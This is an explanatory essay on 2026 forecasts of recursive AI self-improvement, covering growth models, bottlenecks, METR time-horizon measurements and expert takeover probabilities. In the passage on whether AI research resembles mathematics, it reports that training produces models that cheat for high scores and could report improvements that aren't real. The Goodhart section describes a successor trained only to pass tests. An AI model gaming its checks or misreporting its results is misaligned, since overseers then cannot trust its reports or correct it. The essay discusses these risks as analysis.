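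The group also grades its own predictions. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) compared events in 2025 with the scenario and found that quantities were changing at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. A preliminary update in July raised this to about 75%. Most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule.

At 65% of the scenario's pace, the rise from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75%, counting from the month of publication, it would run from about August 2027 to the end of 2028. Before allowing for automated research, Lifland and Kokotajlo expected the real dates to be later because they thought computing power for training and the number of human researchers would grow more slowly.

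In November the group said that AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of the scenario. That comparison covers only how much AI speeds up AI research, while the grades average many predictions. Both could be true if the scenario overestimated progress in most areas but underestimated it in this one.

Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that reality is falling further behind the *AI 2027* scenario. He objects that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a program can mark, while real work is messy. According to OpenAI's figures for its own research work, the length of task that AI completes with 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the scenario projects. Naam uses little data from Anthropic because it hasn't released comparable figures, whereas METR's estimate is about Anthropic. The two findings might therefore differ because the companies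 differ, or because speeding up research is different from completing long tasks alone.

Kokotajlo has a good forecasting record. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* said his 2021 blog post, "What 2026 Looks Like", read like a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the next four years. That is better evidence than most forecasters can offer, but it doesn't show whether he can predict an intelligence explosion, because none occurred in those years.

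### Christiano's prediction

In *Paul Christiano*, an interview by Patel (2026), Paul Christiano put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers don't slow down. He was describing systems that are much better than people at almost everything and that people would have very little chance of controlling. Christiano helped invent the method of training chatbots on people's ratings and used to lead safety work at the US government's AI Safety Institute. He now heads the Alignment Research Center and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, but he gave his predictions as a private citizen.

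Christiano also said that the risk of AI taking over within the next year looks more like 10% than 1%, and would be significantly higher if developers went ahead at full speed without precautions. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026), which collects three lectures from the same month, he puts the chance of a takeover at roughly 50% if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. Half of one in three is about 17%, so the figures are roughly consistent.

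He puts the chance of superintelligence arriving within the year at one in three if nobody slows down. He thinks that is high enough that laboratories should pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Otherwise, he argues, if a laboratory stopped because its systems were becoming dangerous, someone who had stolen them might carry on.

### Whether AI research is like mathematics

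Earlier in 2026, Patel thought superintelligence was probably at least the better part of a decade away. By November, he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he predicts that AI will be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly as early as 2027.

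He changed his mind because of AI's progress in fields where answers are easy to check, above all mathematics. Reinforcement learning is easiest to apply in these fields, and AI research seems to resemble them. Someone who thinks a new method will make training more efficient can try it and measure the result, so a model could learn from its own experiments without a human grading them.

The comparison works well for small improvements but less well for big ones. Checking a formal proof takes almost no time or computing power, but testing an idea at the scale of the largest models can take months and tie up a large share of a company's computers. Testing it on a small model is faster but may give the wrong answer. The system may also learn to raise its score without improving anything. Christiano says that current training methods already produce models that pursue high scores and increasingly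 cheat to get them. An automated researcher that did this could report a long series of improvements that weren't real.

Patel accepts much of what the critics say about current systems. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he says it is "totally wrong" to think that a system like GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work, because it lacks basic abilities to learn. He has argued for a year and a half that this weakness makes models less productive at real jobs. His forecast assumes that AI can become an excellent researcher, and speed up AI research, without first becoming good at learning on the job.

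### Doubts among people who share the worry

Mowshowitz agrees that the dates should move forward and thinks everyone should take superintelligence in 2027 seriously. But he puts the chance of an SAR in 2027 at under 50%, though "not so far under", and worries that some people now treat it as the expected outcome. He points out that when growth is exponential, a small change in how fast it accelerates can change the date dramatically. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if there were still nothing close to an SAR by the end of 2028, even without a slowdown.

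Thezvi also thinks many people overreacted to METR's report because they had ignored earlier signs. He notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that six weeks earlier, Anthropic had already estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. If he is right, the report contained less new information than the sudden change in forecasts suggests. Some of the change would be forecasters catching up, and they would have less reason to expect another jump of the same size.

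Until recently, others who worry about AI expected powerful AI much later. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, an essay on the blog of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gave Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI by early 2027 around a 6% chance of coming true. The essay came out before METR's report, so its author might give a higher figure now, though early 2027 is also very close.

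Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that most people in the AI safety community still think the extreme risks are more likely to be a few years away than a few months. It describes the community as a small world, so the sudden agreement among its best-known members is weaker evidence than if they had reached their views separately. Many of them also rely on a report whose most important evidence Anthropic redacted, so they can't check that evidence.

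Ege Erdil, who debated Kokotajlo in November, expects full automation much later, with a median of 2040. He still gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, according to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. They agreed that this isn't a huge difference, and that either probability is high enough that society needs a plan.

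Their predictions for 2027 are further apart. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence, while Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on the online store Steam and robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

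## The view that the feedback loop is too weak to run away

Many people who doubt that there will be an intelligence explosion agree that AI already helps with AI research, but argue that it helps too little to keep progress accelerating. In *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* (2026), the blogger Noah Smith says the dispute depends on whether ideas get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them.

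Someone can think the feedback loop is weak and still expect AGI soon. Smith is agnostic about an explosion, but he expects AI to become superhuman in most fields within a fairly small number of years even if progress only continues at its current rate.

### How the growth model works

Economists have a standard model of how research effort turns into progress, and Ord sets out a version for AI. Call the efficiency of AI software *A*, so that when *A* doubles, the same computers can do twice as much AI work. Call the amount of research labour *L*. The model then gives the percentage rate at which *A* grows:

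growth rate of *A* = δ × *L*^λ ÷ *A*^β

The constant δ sets the overall pace. The two exponents matter more:

- **λ (lambda) measures how well extra effort turns into progress.** If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.5, they make progress only about 1.4 times as fast, because they duplicate each other's work and have to coordinate.
- **β (beta) measures how fast ideas get harder to find.** If β is 1, then once the software is twice as good, the same team improves it at half the percentage rate.

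When people do the research, better software doesn't create more researchers, so progress slows down unless the field keeps hiring. But if AI does all the research, the amount of labour is the number of computers, *C*, times the efficiency of the software running on them. Replacing *L* with *C* × *A* gives:

growth rate of *A* = δ × *C*^λ × *A*^(λ − β)

If the number of computers stays fixed, everything now depends on whether λ is larger than β. If it is, the growth rate rises as the software improves, and each doubling takes less time than the last. If λ is smaller than β, each doubling takes longer. Researchers usually express this as a ratio, *r* = λ/β, which is how many times software capability doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. When *r* is above 1, automated research can accelerate by itself. (Ord uses the letter *r* for 1 + λ − β, which also has its threshold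 at 1.)

Suppose β is 1 and the first doubling takes six months. If λ is 1.2, each doubling raises the growth rate by about 15%, so the next one takes about 13% less time. The doublings take 6 months, then 5.2, then 4.5, and infinitely many of them would take only about 46 months in total. If λ is 0.5, each doubling takes about 41% longer than the last, so they take 6 months, then 8.5, then 12.

| Doublings of software efficiency | λ = 1.2 | λ = 1 | λ = 0.5 |
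|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (twice as efficient) | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 5 (32 times) | 23 months | 30 months | 5.6 years |
| 10 (about 1,000 times) | 35 months | 5 years | 37 years |
| 20 (about a million times) | 43 months | 10 years | over 1,200 years |

The doubling times don't require λ to be as high as 1.2, which may look too generous because economists normally assume that λ is at most 1. They depend only on the gap between λ and β, so λ = 0.8 with β = 0.6 would produce the same column. That change would raise *r* from 1.2 to 1.33 without changing the doubling times, so *r* shows whether a loop can run away but not how fast.

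Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects software to become infinitely efficient on some date. People who use the model think it will stop matching reality before then but could be accurate for much of the rise. He also points out that *A* measures efficiency, so the model describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour, with more and more workers of the same ability. AI researchers could look for ways to make their successors more intelligent, which might make the real process faster than in the model.

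### Estimates of *r*

Nobody has measured *r* for fully automated AI research, because no laboratory has fully automated it. Forecasters instead estimate it from past human research by comparing the growth in effort with the growth in efficiency. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) concludes from empirical evidence that feedback could overcome diminishing returns. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden used a range for *r* from 0.4 to 3.6. The middle value, 1.2, is above the threshold, but a good part of the range is below it.

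In Chan and colleagues' example, each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. This corresponds to a gap of about 0.4 between λ and β, twice the gap in the runaway column of the table.

Small errors in these estimates can move *r* from above 1 to below it. Suppose software efficiency doubled six times while research effort doubled five times, which gives an *r* of 1.2. But laboratories also bought many more computers over the same period, so their researchers could run more experiments. If the extra computers were responsible for two of the six doublings, the researchers were responsible for only four, and *r* falls to 0.8. Estimating *r* therefore requires deciding how much past progress came from researchers and how much from computers, which are hard to separate because both grew at the same time.

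### Computing power as a bottleneck

The growth model counts labour as the only input to research, but AI researchers also need computers for their experiments. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. If it is high, better researchers can make do with less computing power by designing experiments carefully and running only the promising ones. If it is low, ideas have to be tested in experiments that need a lot of computing power, and extra researchers mostly wait for their turn to use the computers.

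Suppose the elasticity is 0.5 and the model gives labour and computing power equal weight. Research output is then 2 × *L* × *C* ÷ (*L* + *C*). One unit of each produces one unit of output. With computing power fixed, ten times as much labour raises output to 1.8, and a hundred times as much raises it to 1.98. Output stays below 2 however much labour is added. If the elasticity were 2 instead, a hundred times as much labour would raise output about thirtyfold, and adding more labour could raise it without limit.

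With the low elasticity, Chan and colleagues' 20 million automated researchers would roughly double the pace of research, and further gains would require more computers. But this ceiling assumes that labour and computing power have equal weights. If computing power had a weight of only one tenth, unlimited labour could raise output tenfold. A laboratory could then do ten years of research in one, though the feedback loop would still not run away.

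*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates the elasticity using two models. In the baseline model, labour and computing power can replace each other fairly well, so an explosion remains possible if ideas don't get harder to find too quickly. In the "frontier experiments" model, they are poor substitutes, so an explosion is impossible even if ideas stay easy to find.

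The two models differ in how large a useful experiment has to be, a question Chan and colleagues also left open. More efficient software lets the same computers run more experiments on AI models of any given ability. But if useful experiments have to grow as fast as the largest AI models, and those models grow as fast as the supply of computers, the number of useful experiments hardly rises.

Recent progress is hard to interpret for the same reason. According to *Iron Makes Iron*, some critics of METR's report on Anthropic think the company's progress comes mainly from its spending on computing power, which has grown even faster. METR replies that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. But computing power for experiments is separate from training compute, so it could still have contributed.

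*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* argues that researchers should test such claims directly, because experts "disagree wildly". A laboratory could, for example, give similar teams different amounts of computing power and compare how much each improves the same training method. If a team with a tenth of the computing power made nearly as much progress, computing power would look like a much weaker limit on progress. The result might still not apply to the largest models, where the test would be most expensive.

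### How delays and harder problems can end a runaway

Each round of self-improvement takes time, because a laboratory has to train the new system, test it and put it to work before it can contribute to the next round. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time, and shows that progress can't become infinitely fast by a fixed date unless the generation time shrinks towards zero, however much each round improves the system.

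Training runs can take three months or more. In the runaway column of the table, the doubling time falls to three months after about 23 months. If each round of research then produced one doubling and couldn't take less than three months, the acceleration would stop, but software would still become 16 times as efficient every year. Ord's point is therefore a good reason to doubt that progress will become unlimited, but a much weaker reason to expect it to be slow enough for people to keep up.

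He also shows that progress can stay faster than exponential for ever without becoming infinite by any date. Ruling out infinite progress by some date therefore doesn't rule out an explosion. In one such case, the growth rate rises in proportion to the logarithm of *A*. Earlier models left these cases out because they assumed that the growth rate depends on a power of *A*.

In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) uses a number much like the reproduction number of a disease. It compares how much an improvement in AI helps later research with how much harder that research becomes. The effects of small improvements grow from one round to the next if the number is above 1 and fade if it is below 1.

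Burtsev counts only the part of a model's help with research that reaches the next system. Suppose a better model could make research 4% more productive, but half of that gain is lost because people can't review its work quickly enough. If research also becomes 3% harder, the number is 2 ÷ 3, or about 0.67. If the company improved its review process so that 80% of the gain got through, the number would rise to about 1.07, crossing the threshold of 1 without any change in the model's ability.

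In Burtsev's basic model, more money or computing power speeds up progress without pushing the feedback loop past the threshold for a runaway. Fast progress therefore doesn't prove a runaway, since heavy spending could also cause it. A loop that has just crossed the threshold may look like ordinary progress for a while, so the absence of a visible explosion is only weak evidence against one.

A runaway can also end as research gets harder. In Burtsev's example, ability runs from 0 today to 1 at the limit of the current approach, with AGI at 0.5 and superintelligence at 0.8. Each gain in ability makes research harder, and this effect is twice as strong at AGI as today and five times as strong at superintelligence. If AI's help starts at two and a half times the threshold and stays the same size, the loop is still above the threshold at AGI but drops below it at 0.6. Progress then continues,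 but no longer as a runaway. A scientific advance could move the limit and start the process again. Burtsev chose these values to show how the model behaves, not as a forecast.

In the model, measuring one company at a time can also understate the strength of the feedback loop. For example, two laboratories might each have a loop strength of 0.6. If each also benefits from the other's improvements with a strength of 0.5, because staff move between them and they publish some of their work, the combined strength is 1.1. Together they could sustain an acceleration that neither could sustain alone.

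### Naam's estimate of the loop's strength

Ramez Naam, a futurist and science-fiction novelist, calibrated a model of the software feedback loop to current data. He concludes in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. On a scale where the loop becomes self-sustaining at 1, its current strength would be about 0.1 to 0.2.

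In a feedback loop with a strength of 0.2, each improvement leads to another a fifth of its size, and the whole series adds up to 1.25 times the original improvement. With a strength of 0.1, it adds up to about 1.11 times. At either strength, AI would make each human advance somewhat more valuable, but the effect would soon die out.

A large part of the case for a weak loop is that much more AI activity has produced only a little more research. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), Naam says that OpenAI's token use per researcher grew 124-fold, while experiments per researcher grew only 1.6-fold. That is about seven doublings of token use, each accompanied on average by about 7% more experiments.

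Tokens are a poor measure of research labour, though. A company may use millions of them on chores that nobody would have paid a person to do. The number of experiments is also a poor measure of progress, because AI could help researchers choose better experiments or run larger ones. And if a shortage of computers limited the number of experiments, the ratio mostly reflects that shortage and gives little information about how useful the AI's ideas were.

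The main reply to Naam is that the loop may get much stronger as people do less of the work. If people do 10% of a research project and AI does the rest almost instantly, the project goes about ten times as fast as before. If the human share falls to 1%, it goes about a hundred times as fast. A measurement made while people still do essential parts of the research could therefore badly underestimate the loop's strength after they stop.

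Naam answers that diminishing returns remain even if AI does *all* the research and coding. He expects AI to do research on its own eventually, but doubts this will lead to runaway superintelligence without a major conceptual breakthrough. He is right that full automation doesn't guarantee a runaway, since *r* can still be below 1 in the growth model. But full automation would remove one cause of the weak feedback he measured, and nobody knows how much of the shortfall this would eliminate.

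METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing at about twice its historical rate came after Naam's calculation. The two could be consistent, because even a weak loop can produce a visible speed-up if AI has improved a great deal. If each doubling of AI's capability makes research only 7% faster, eight doublings make it about 1.7 times as fast. To tell whether the loop is above the threshold, researchers would also need to know how much harder the research became over those doublings.

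### Whether a million copies would help

In his essay on agents, Naam questions whether a company could start an intelligence explosion by running enormous numbers of AI researchers at once. He argues that adding agents speeds up work but helps much less with solving harder problems. In the experiments he examined, the gains on harder problems often shrank very quickly as agents were added, and sometimes stopped altogether. He thinks models of an explosion greatly overestimate what a billion agents could achieve.

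This makes sense if the agents are copies of one model. A hundred copies may have the same few ideas about a problem and miss a solution that one of a hundred people with different training might find. In the growth model, this overlap would mean a low λ. *Lossy self-improvement* similarly predicts that friction and repetition will increase as laboratories use more agents and computing power. It also predicts that AI models will become central to developing their successors, but without the runaway that others expect.

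Some evidence goes against Naam's view. Smith notes in the introduction to the essay that many people attribute OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open problem in mathematics, to a large swarm of agents. A swarm can try many approaches and keep the one that works, if something can recognise a correct answer. Naam says there is less experimental data than he would like, and that he will recalibrate as more arrives. His curves also describe today's agents and ways of organising them, and laboratories are trying to improve both.

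### Whether ideas get harder to find quickly enough

The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas base their doubts on spending. According to Smith, they find that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of it has cost more than the last. They also estimate a model of recursive self-improvement and conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely.

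The rising difficulty of research can stop an explosion only if the work needed for each improvement grows faster than the supply of AI labour. Suppose each doubling of software efficiency takes 50% more work than the last, but also doubles the amount of work the same computers can do. Each doubling then takes only 75% as long as the one before, and the loop runs away even though ideas keep getting harder to find. If each doubling took three times as much work as the last, it would take 50% longer and the process would slow down. So Garicano and Imas's conclusion lowers the probability of an explosion, but the finding that β is above zero doesn't show that *r* is below 1.

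Their finding about spending more directly challenges people who extend current trends. *Addressing Objections to the Intelligence Explosion* puts the odds of explosive growth at about 60%, mainly because such growth would follow if the trends driving AI improvement continued at close to their current rates. If those trends depend on ever larger budgets, they could slow when investors become unwilling to pay. AI might make up for this by becoming cheap research labour, but only if it did so before the money ran short.

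Tom Cunningham and colleagues reached a less settled conclusion in September 2026. They looked at elasticities, the percentage changes in one quantity that follow from a 1% change in another. For example, if 1% better AI made research 0.6% more productive, and 1% more productive research made AI 0.9% better, a 1% improvement in AI would lead to a further improvement of 0.54%. The further improvement would have to be at least 1% for the acceleration to sustain itself. Burtsev says this condition is closely related to his own.

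Cunningham and colleagues found that the feedback loops are not yet strong enough to run away but are getting stronger. This is compatible with Naam's figure for today but makes it less reassuring about the future. If the strength were 0.2 now and doubled every year, to take an illustrative rate, it would pass the threshold in a little over two years. Forecasters therefore need to know the trend as well as the current level.

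### Thorstad's objection

Thorstad's critique is broader than these estimates, because he questions whether anyone has given good enough reasons to take an intelligence explosion seriously. He rejects the hypothesis that the general intelligence of AI systems will grow at an accelerating rate through recursive self-improvement, and that this will bring about a break in human history. He thinks such an extraordinary claim requires strong evidence, because the acceleration would have to last a long time and overcome every obstacle.

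Besides the growing difficulty of finding good ideas, he lists several other obstacles. A process can't go faster than its slowest essential step, so speeding up the other steps eventually stops helping. Hardware has physical limits. In fields such as chess and weather forecasting, large increases in computing power have often produced much smaller increases in performance. No single obstacle makes an explosion impossible, but its supporters have to explain why none of them would stop it early.

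The best reply uses Thorstad's own example of semiconductor research, which became 18 times less productive between 1971 and 2014. The industry therefore needed about 18 times as much research effort to keep up the pace, which is a little over four doublings. Over the same 43 years, the number of transistors on a chip doubled roughly 21 times, or about once every two years. That is about five doublings of the transistor count for each doubling of research effort, far above the threshold of 1.

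Chip progress didn't become explosive, because more transistors don't automatically produce more semiconductor researchers. AI software might be different, since more efficient software directly increases the number of automated researchers. Thorstad still has a good objection that twice as many transistors or AI workers may not mean twice as much intelligence. Ord's remark that the standard model describes an explosion in labour supports this objection.

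But an explosion in labour could still be very dangerous. If AI made a laboratory ten times as fast for two years and then hit a bottleneck, the speed-up might not count as the lasting acceleration that Thorstad rejects. The laboratory's safety researchers, and everyone else, would still have only two years to deal with twenty years' worth of progress.

### Whether AI would run out of data

More researchers and computers may not help if there is nothing useful to train on. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* (July 2026) argues that scenarios in which AI transforms the world within a year of automating its own research overlook several such problems.

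Synthetic data can fill the gap where software can check the answers. An AI system can write many mathematics problems, attempt them, and keep only the solutions that pass the check. Games are even easier, because the system can play as often as its computers allow. DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered chess in four hours this way. A company can't do the same for hospital management or diplomacy, where the results of a decision may take years to appear and there is no reliable simulator.

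People who expect an explosion accept this difference but think automated researchers could deal with it. In the scenario Transformer describes, AI first learns to do its own research, where answers are easy to check and the experts work in the same building. It then develops an algorithm that learns as efficiently as people do. After that, it needs only a small amount of human data or real-world experience in each new field. Patel also expects automated engineers to build tens of thousands of times more training environments than exist today.

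Transformer replies that efficient learning will probably require new paradigms, the same obstacle Sutton and Javed described. But AI might overcome it, because researchers can easily check whether an algorithm learns from less data by training it on a small sample and measuring the result. A system that could do only checkable research might therefore find the algorithm that lets it learn to do the rest.

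### Whether AI can judge its own improvements

A loop also needs a way to tell whether a change is an improvement. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 recent papers and found that this was the limiting factor in every kind of self-improvement it covered. Systems improved most when a formal proof checker or something similarly strict judged the results, and least when they relied only on their own assessments. Nearly all the papers studied systems that improve against a fixed external standard, with people still auditing the results.

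Without outside feedback, language models often fail to correct their own reasoning, and trying can make their answers worse. The survey also describes a test in which nine language models revised their own literary translations. The revisions mostly improved style, fluency and terminology, and did less to fix errors in meaning. A loop built on such revisions could keep improving the prose without making it more accurate.

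Tom Reed's *The Goodhart Singularity* also argues that the need for checkable answers limits the gains. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. If a school judges its teachers by exam results, some will teach only what is on the exam. An automated researcher might similarly train its successor to do well on the test and little else, and the error could grow because each generation would also help to design the next test.

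The reply is that laboratories can keep changing the tests, check new models on real work, and compare several measures that are hard to cheat on all at once. This should catch the crudest failures, and commercial customers will notice if a model with a higher score is no better at the work they need done. But all this checking brings slow human judgement back into the loop, which limits how fast it can run.

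Chen and colleagues could see only what the leading companies publish, so it is unclear how far the survey's findings apply to those companies. They also point out that better checks would not fully solve the problem of research taste, since somebody first has to decide what is worth testing. If AI remains poor at deciding this, people could keep a small but essential part of the work, and the loop could go no faster than they do.

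## Evidence on whether research is now producing general agents

The argument that a dangerous general agent is far off because few people are working on one assumes that most of the relevant effort is going into something else and that this effort isn't producing general agents by accident. Constantin wrote in 2023, and the evidence on both points has changed a great deal since then.

### What the laboratories are trying to build

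In a September 2026 post on research acceleration, OpenAI said it aimed to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Such a system would have to choose experiments, run them for days, notice when a result looked wrong and change its plan. It would therefore need much of what Constantin thought a general agent needed, at least within AI research. OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration* (2026), cautions that the company's reporting "should not be read as an intention to pursue full RSI", or recursive self-improvement. The two positions are compatible if people keep directing the automated researcher, but nothing about the technology would force people to do so.

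According to Aguirre, the founders of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI all set out to develop AGI, and Meta and Microsoft now pursue much the same goal. Aguirre campaigns against building AGI, so he has a reason to stress how many companies want it, but he relies on the companies' own charters and mission statements. Because those could be partly advertising, how the companies train their models is better evidence of what they want.

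Much of that training now takes place in simulated workplaces. Engineers might build a copy of an accounting program, fill it with invented invoices, and write a test for whether the books balance. The agent then learns the job by reinforcement learning. In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on such environments over the following year. This is well-funded product work, and it trains systems to pursue a goal over many steps by acting and observing the results. Constantin had expected such work to depend on a few isolated enthusiasts.

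Training a system on a thousand jobs could still produce one that does those thousand jobs and little else. So the training shows that companies want agents, probably for as many kinds of work as possible, but not that they will get general ones.

Nobody outside the companies knows how they divide money and staff between agents and other work. The companies themselves might struggle to work this out, because one large training run produces the model behind both a chatbot and a coding agent. OpenAI has released a partial figure, though it doesn't show what share of the total goes to agents. The documented working weeks OpenAI spent on safety and alignment (which includes making models behave as intended) rose by 77% between January and September 2026, the largest absolute increase of any major research area.

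### Whether it matters what most papers are about

University researchers have more varied aims. In the AAAI survey, 77% of respondents prioritized systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits, while 23% prioritized pursuing AGI directly. Defenders of the argument from research directions could reasonably cite this result.

AGI is a common enough goal that some researchers have publicly opposed it. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025), by sixteen authors from universities, companies and nonprofits, argues that the field should pursue many specific goals instead. People rarely write such papers about fringe goals. The paper is weaker evidence that researchers are all working on the same thing, because one of its main complaints is that they only appear to agree. OpenAI's charter, for example, defines AGI by economically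 valuable work, while other definitions use the variety of tasks a system can do or what it can learn.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also argue that incentives and luck can lead a whole field to adopt a goal it hasn't justified, which supports Constantin's view. Chasing the top score on popular benchmarks is one result. They note that researchers neglected deep learning for decades while the industry concentrated on expert systems, programs built from hand-written rules. If today's field has become too uniform in the same way, it could be slow to find an idea from outside the main methods.

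A count of papers is a poor guide to when a general agent will arrive, because the largest models need far more computing power than a typical paper does. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025* found that companies produced nearly 90% of the notable AI models of 2024, although universities remained the leading source of highly cited research. If 95% of papers were about tasks like reading X-rays and forecasting floods, and the other 5% came from the companies with most of the computing power, the first general agent would very likely come from those companies. Some of the other papers would help too, since a method for training an X-ray reader on less data may also work on an agent.

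Universities matter more if the critics in the previous sections are right and AGI needs a new idea, because the number of academics looking for one would then affect when AGI arrives. Continual backprop, for instance, came from Sutton's university group.

### How METR measures agents

What these efforts have produced is harder to establish. The best-known evidence is METR's time horizon, the length of task that an agent can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method, which has three steps:

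1. METR hires skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do each task as quickly as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length, so one very slow attempt doesn't distort it much.
2. An AI agent makes six attempts at each of more than a hundred tasks, nearly all in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. A program scores the results, and staff review suspicious runs for cheating.
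3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task.

The curve has a simple form. If *t* is the task's length and *h* is the 50% time horizon, then:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^*s*)

When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half. The exponent *s* controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is *h* divided by 4^(1/*s*), so if *s* is 0.6, it is about a tenth of *h*.

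The table gives the 50% horizons of some leading models. The first five are from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). The last is from METR's November update, which *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) describes based on a report in The Information. METR measured this last horizon on a different set of tasks.

| Model | Released | Length of task |
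|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a working week |

These figures measure how long the tasks take people, and agents usually finish several times faster when they succeed. A 50% horizon describes average success across tasks of that length, and the odds vary from task to task. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

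*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, calculated that horizons had been doubling about every 3.5 months since 2024, twice as fast as before. It gave the expansion of reinforcement learning as a likely cause, and predicted that the doubling time would return to seven months by the end of 2026, once laboratories could no longer expand reinforcement learning so quickly. Faisal reports a doubling time of 3.6 months in the November update, so the slowdown hadn't appeared by then. Companies' research on agents seems to have worked, at least on tasks like METR's.

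### Weaknesses of the time horizon

The numbers are much less precise than the table makes them look. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks, which left few that were too hard for it. METR (2026) had already acknowledged in January that few tasks in the set were beyond the latest models. In March, METR (2026) described a modelling mistake whose correction cut recent horizons by up to 20%. By May it was warning that values above 16 hours were unreliable.

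The earlier part of the trend also rests on little data. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the leading models of 2025 had time horizons between one and four hours, and only 14 tasks fell in that range. Solving one more task therefore raises the success rate in that range by 7 percentage points.

Time horizons at 80% success have grown more slowly than the headline horizons, which are measured at 50%. GPT-4's horizon was 4 minutes at 50% success and 37 seconds at 80%, a ratio of about six. Claude Opus 4.6's horizons were about 12 hours and one hour, a ratio of nearly twelve. Readers of the forum post noticed that the 80% results for recent models lay close to the earlier trend line while the 50% results rose above it, and they suspected that noise had inflated the 50% results. METR considers the two trends very similar. If the gap is real, agents now sometimes complete very long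 jobs but still fail fairly often at short ones, so it is risky to leave them unsupervised.

The tasks are also unusually tidy. In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin criticises METR for using a small and biased sample of people to set the task lengths, and for choosing tasks very unlike real work. METR had listed several of these differences itself. A program must be able to score each answer, which leaves little room for judgement. The agent doesn't deal with anyone else, and mistakes rarely have lasting consequences. METR also asked maintainers of open-source software to review AI-written bug fixes that had passed a popular benchmark's automatic tests. According to METR's *Notes*, the maintainers would have rejected about half of them.

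### Longer tasks and tasks that need judgement

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's newest measurements, which include much longer tasks and some where success is hard to define. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays an account in MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

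Designing a good test takes much of the same skill as designing a good experiment, so the first result is direct evidence about research taste. But it covers only one kind of task, and a handful of METR employees judged the designs. Still, the contrast with week-long programming tasks is what one would expect if reinforcement learning mostly improves work that a program can check. Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, found that AI progress has clearly accelerated since reasoning models appeared in 2024, but it also warns that the acceleration may not extend to work where correctness is hard to verify.

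Agents look less capable in OpenAI's records of real research than on METR's tasks. OpenAI estimates that in October its agents succeeded at 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. The 50% horizon on real work was therefore probably under three hours. Success also varied widely by type of task. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 72% at answering technical questions, but only 29% at creating environments for training and testing models.

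Naam calculates from the companies' data that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's benchmark trend are 33 and 41 times longer. Part of the difference arises because METR times contractors who start without any background, and a job that takes them two hours might take an employee who knows the code 20 minutes. Naam says this could explain a gap of up to about ten times, but not one of thirty or forty.

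The same records show rapid improvement on longer tasks. In March, OpenAI's agents succeeded at 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks. By October, they had a higher success rate on tasks twice as long. This is compatible with Naam's finding of slow growth at 80% success if agents have learned to do more of the hard tasks without becoming much more reliable on the easy ones. OpenAI warns that its staff may also have changed which tasks they give the agents, which could have raised or lowered the success rates.

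### Learning an unfamiliar game

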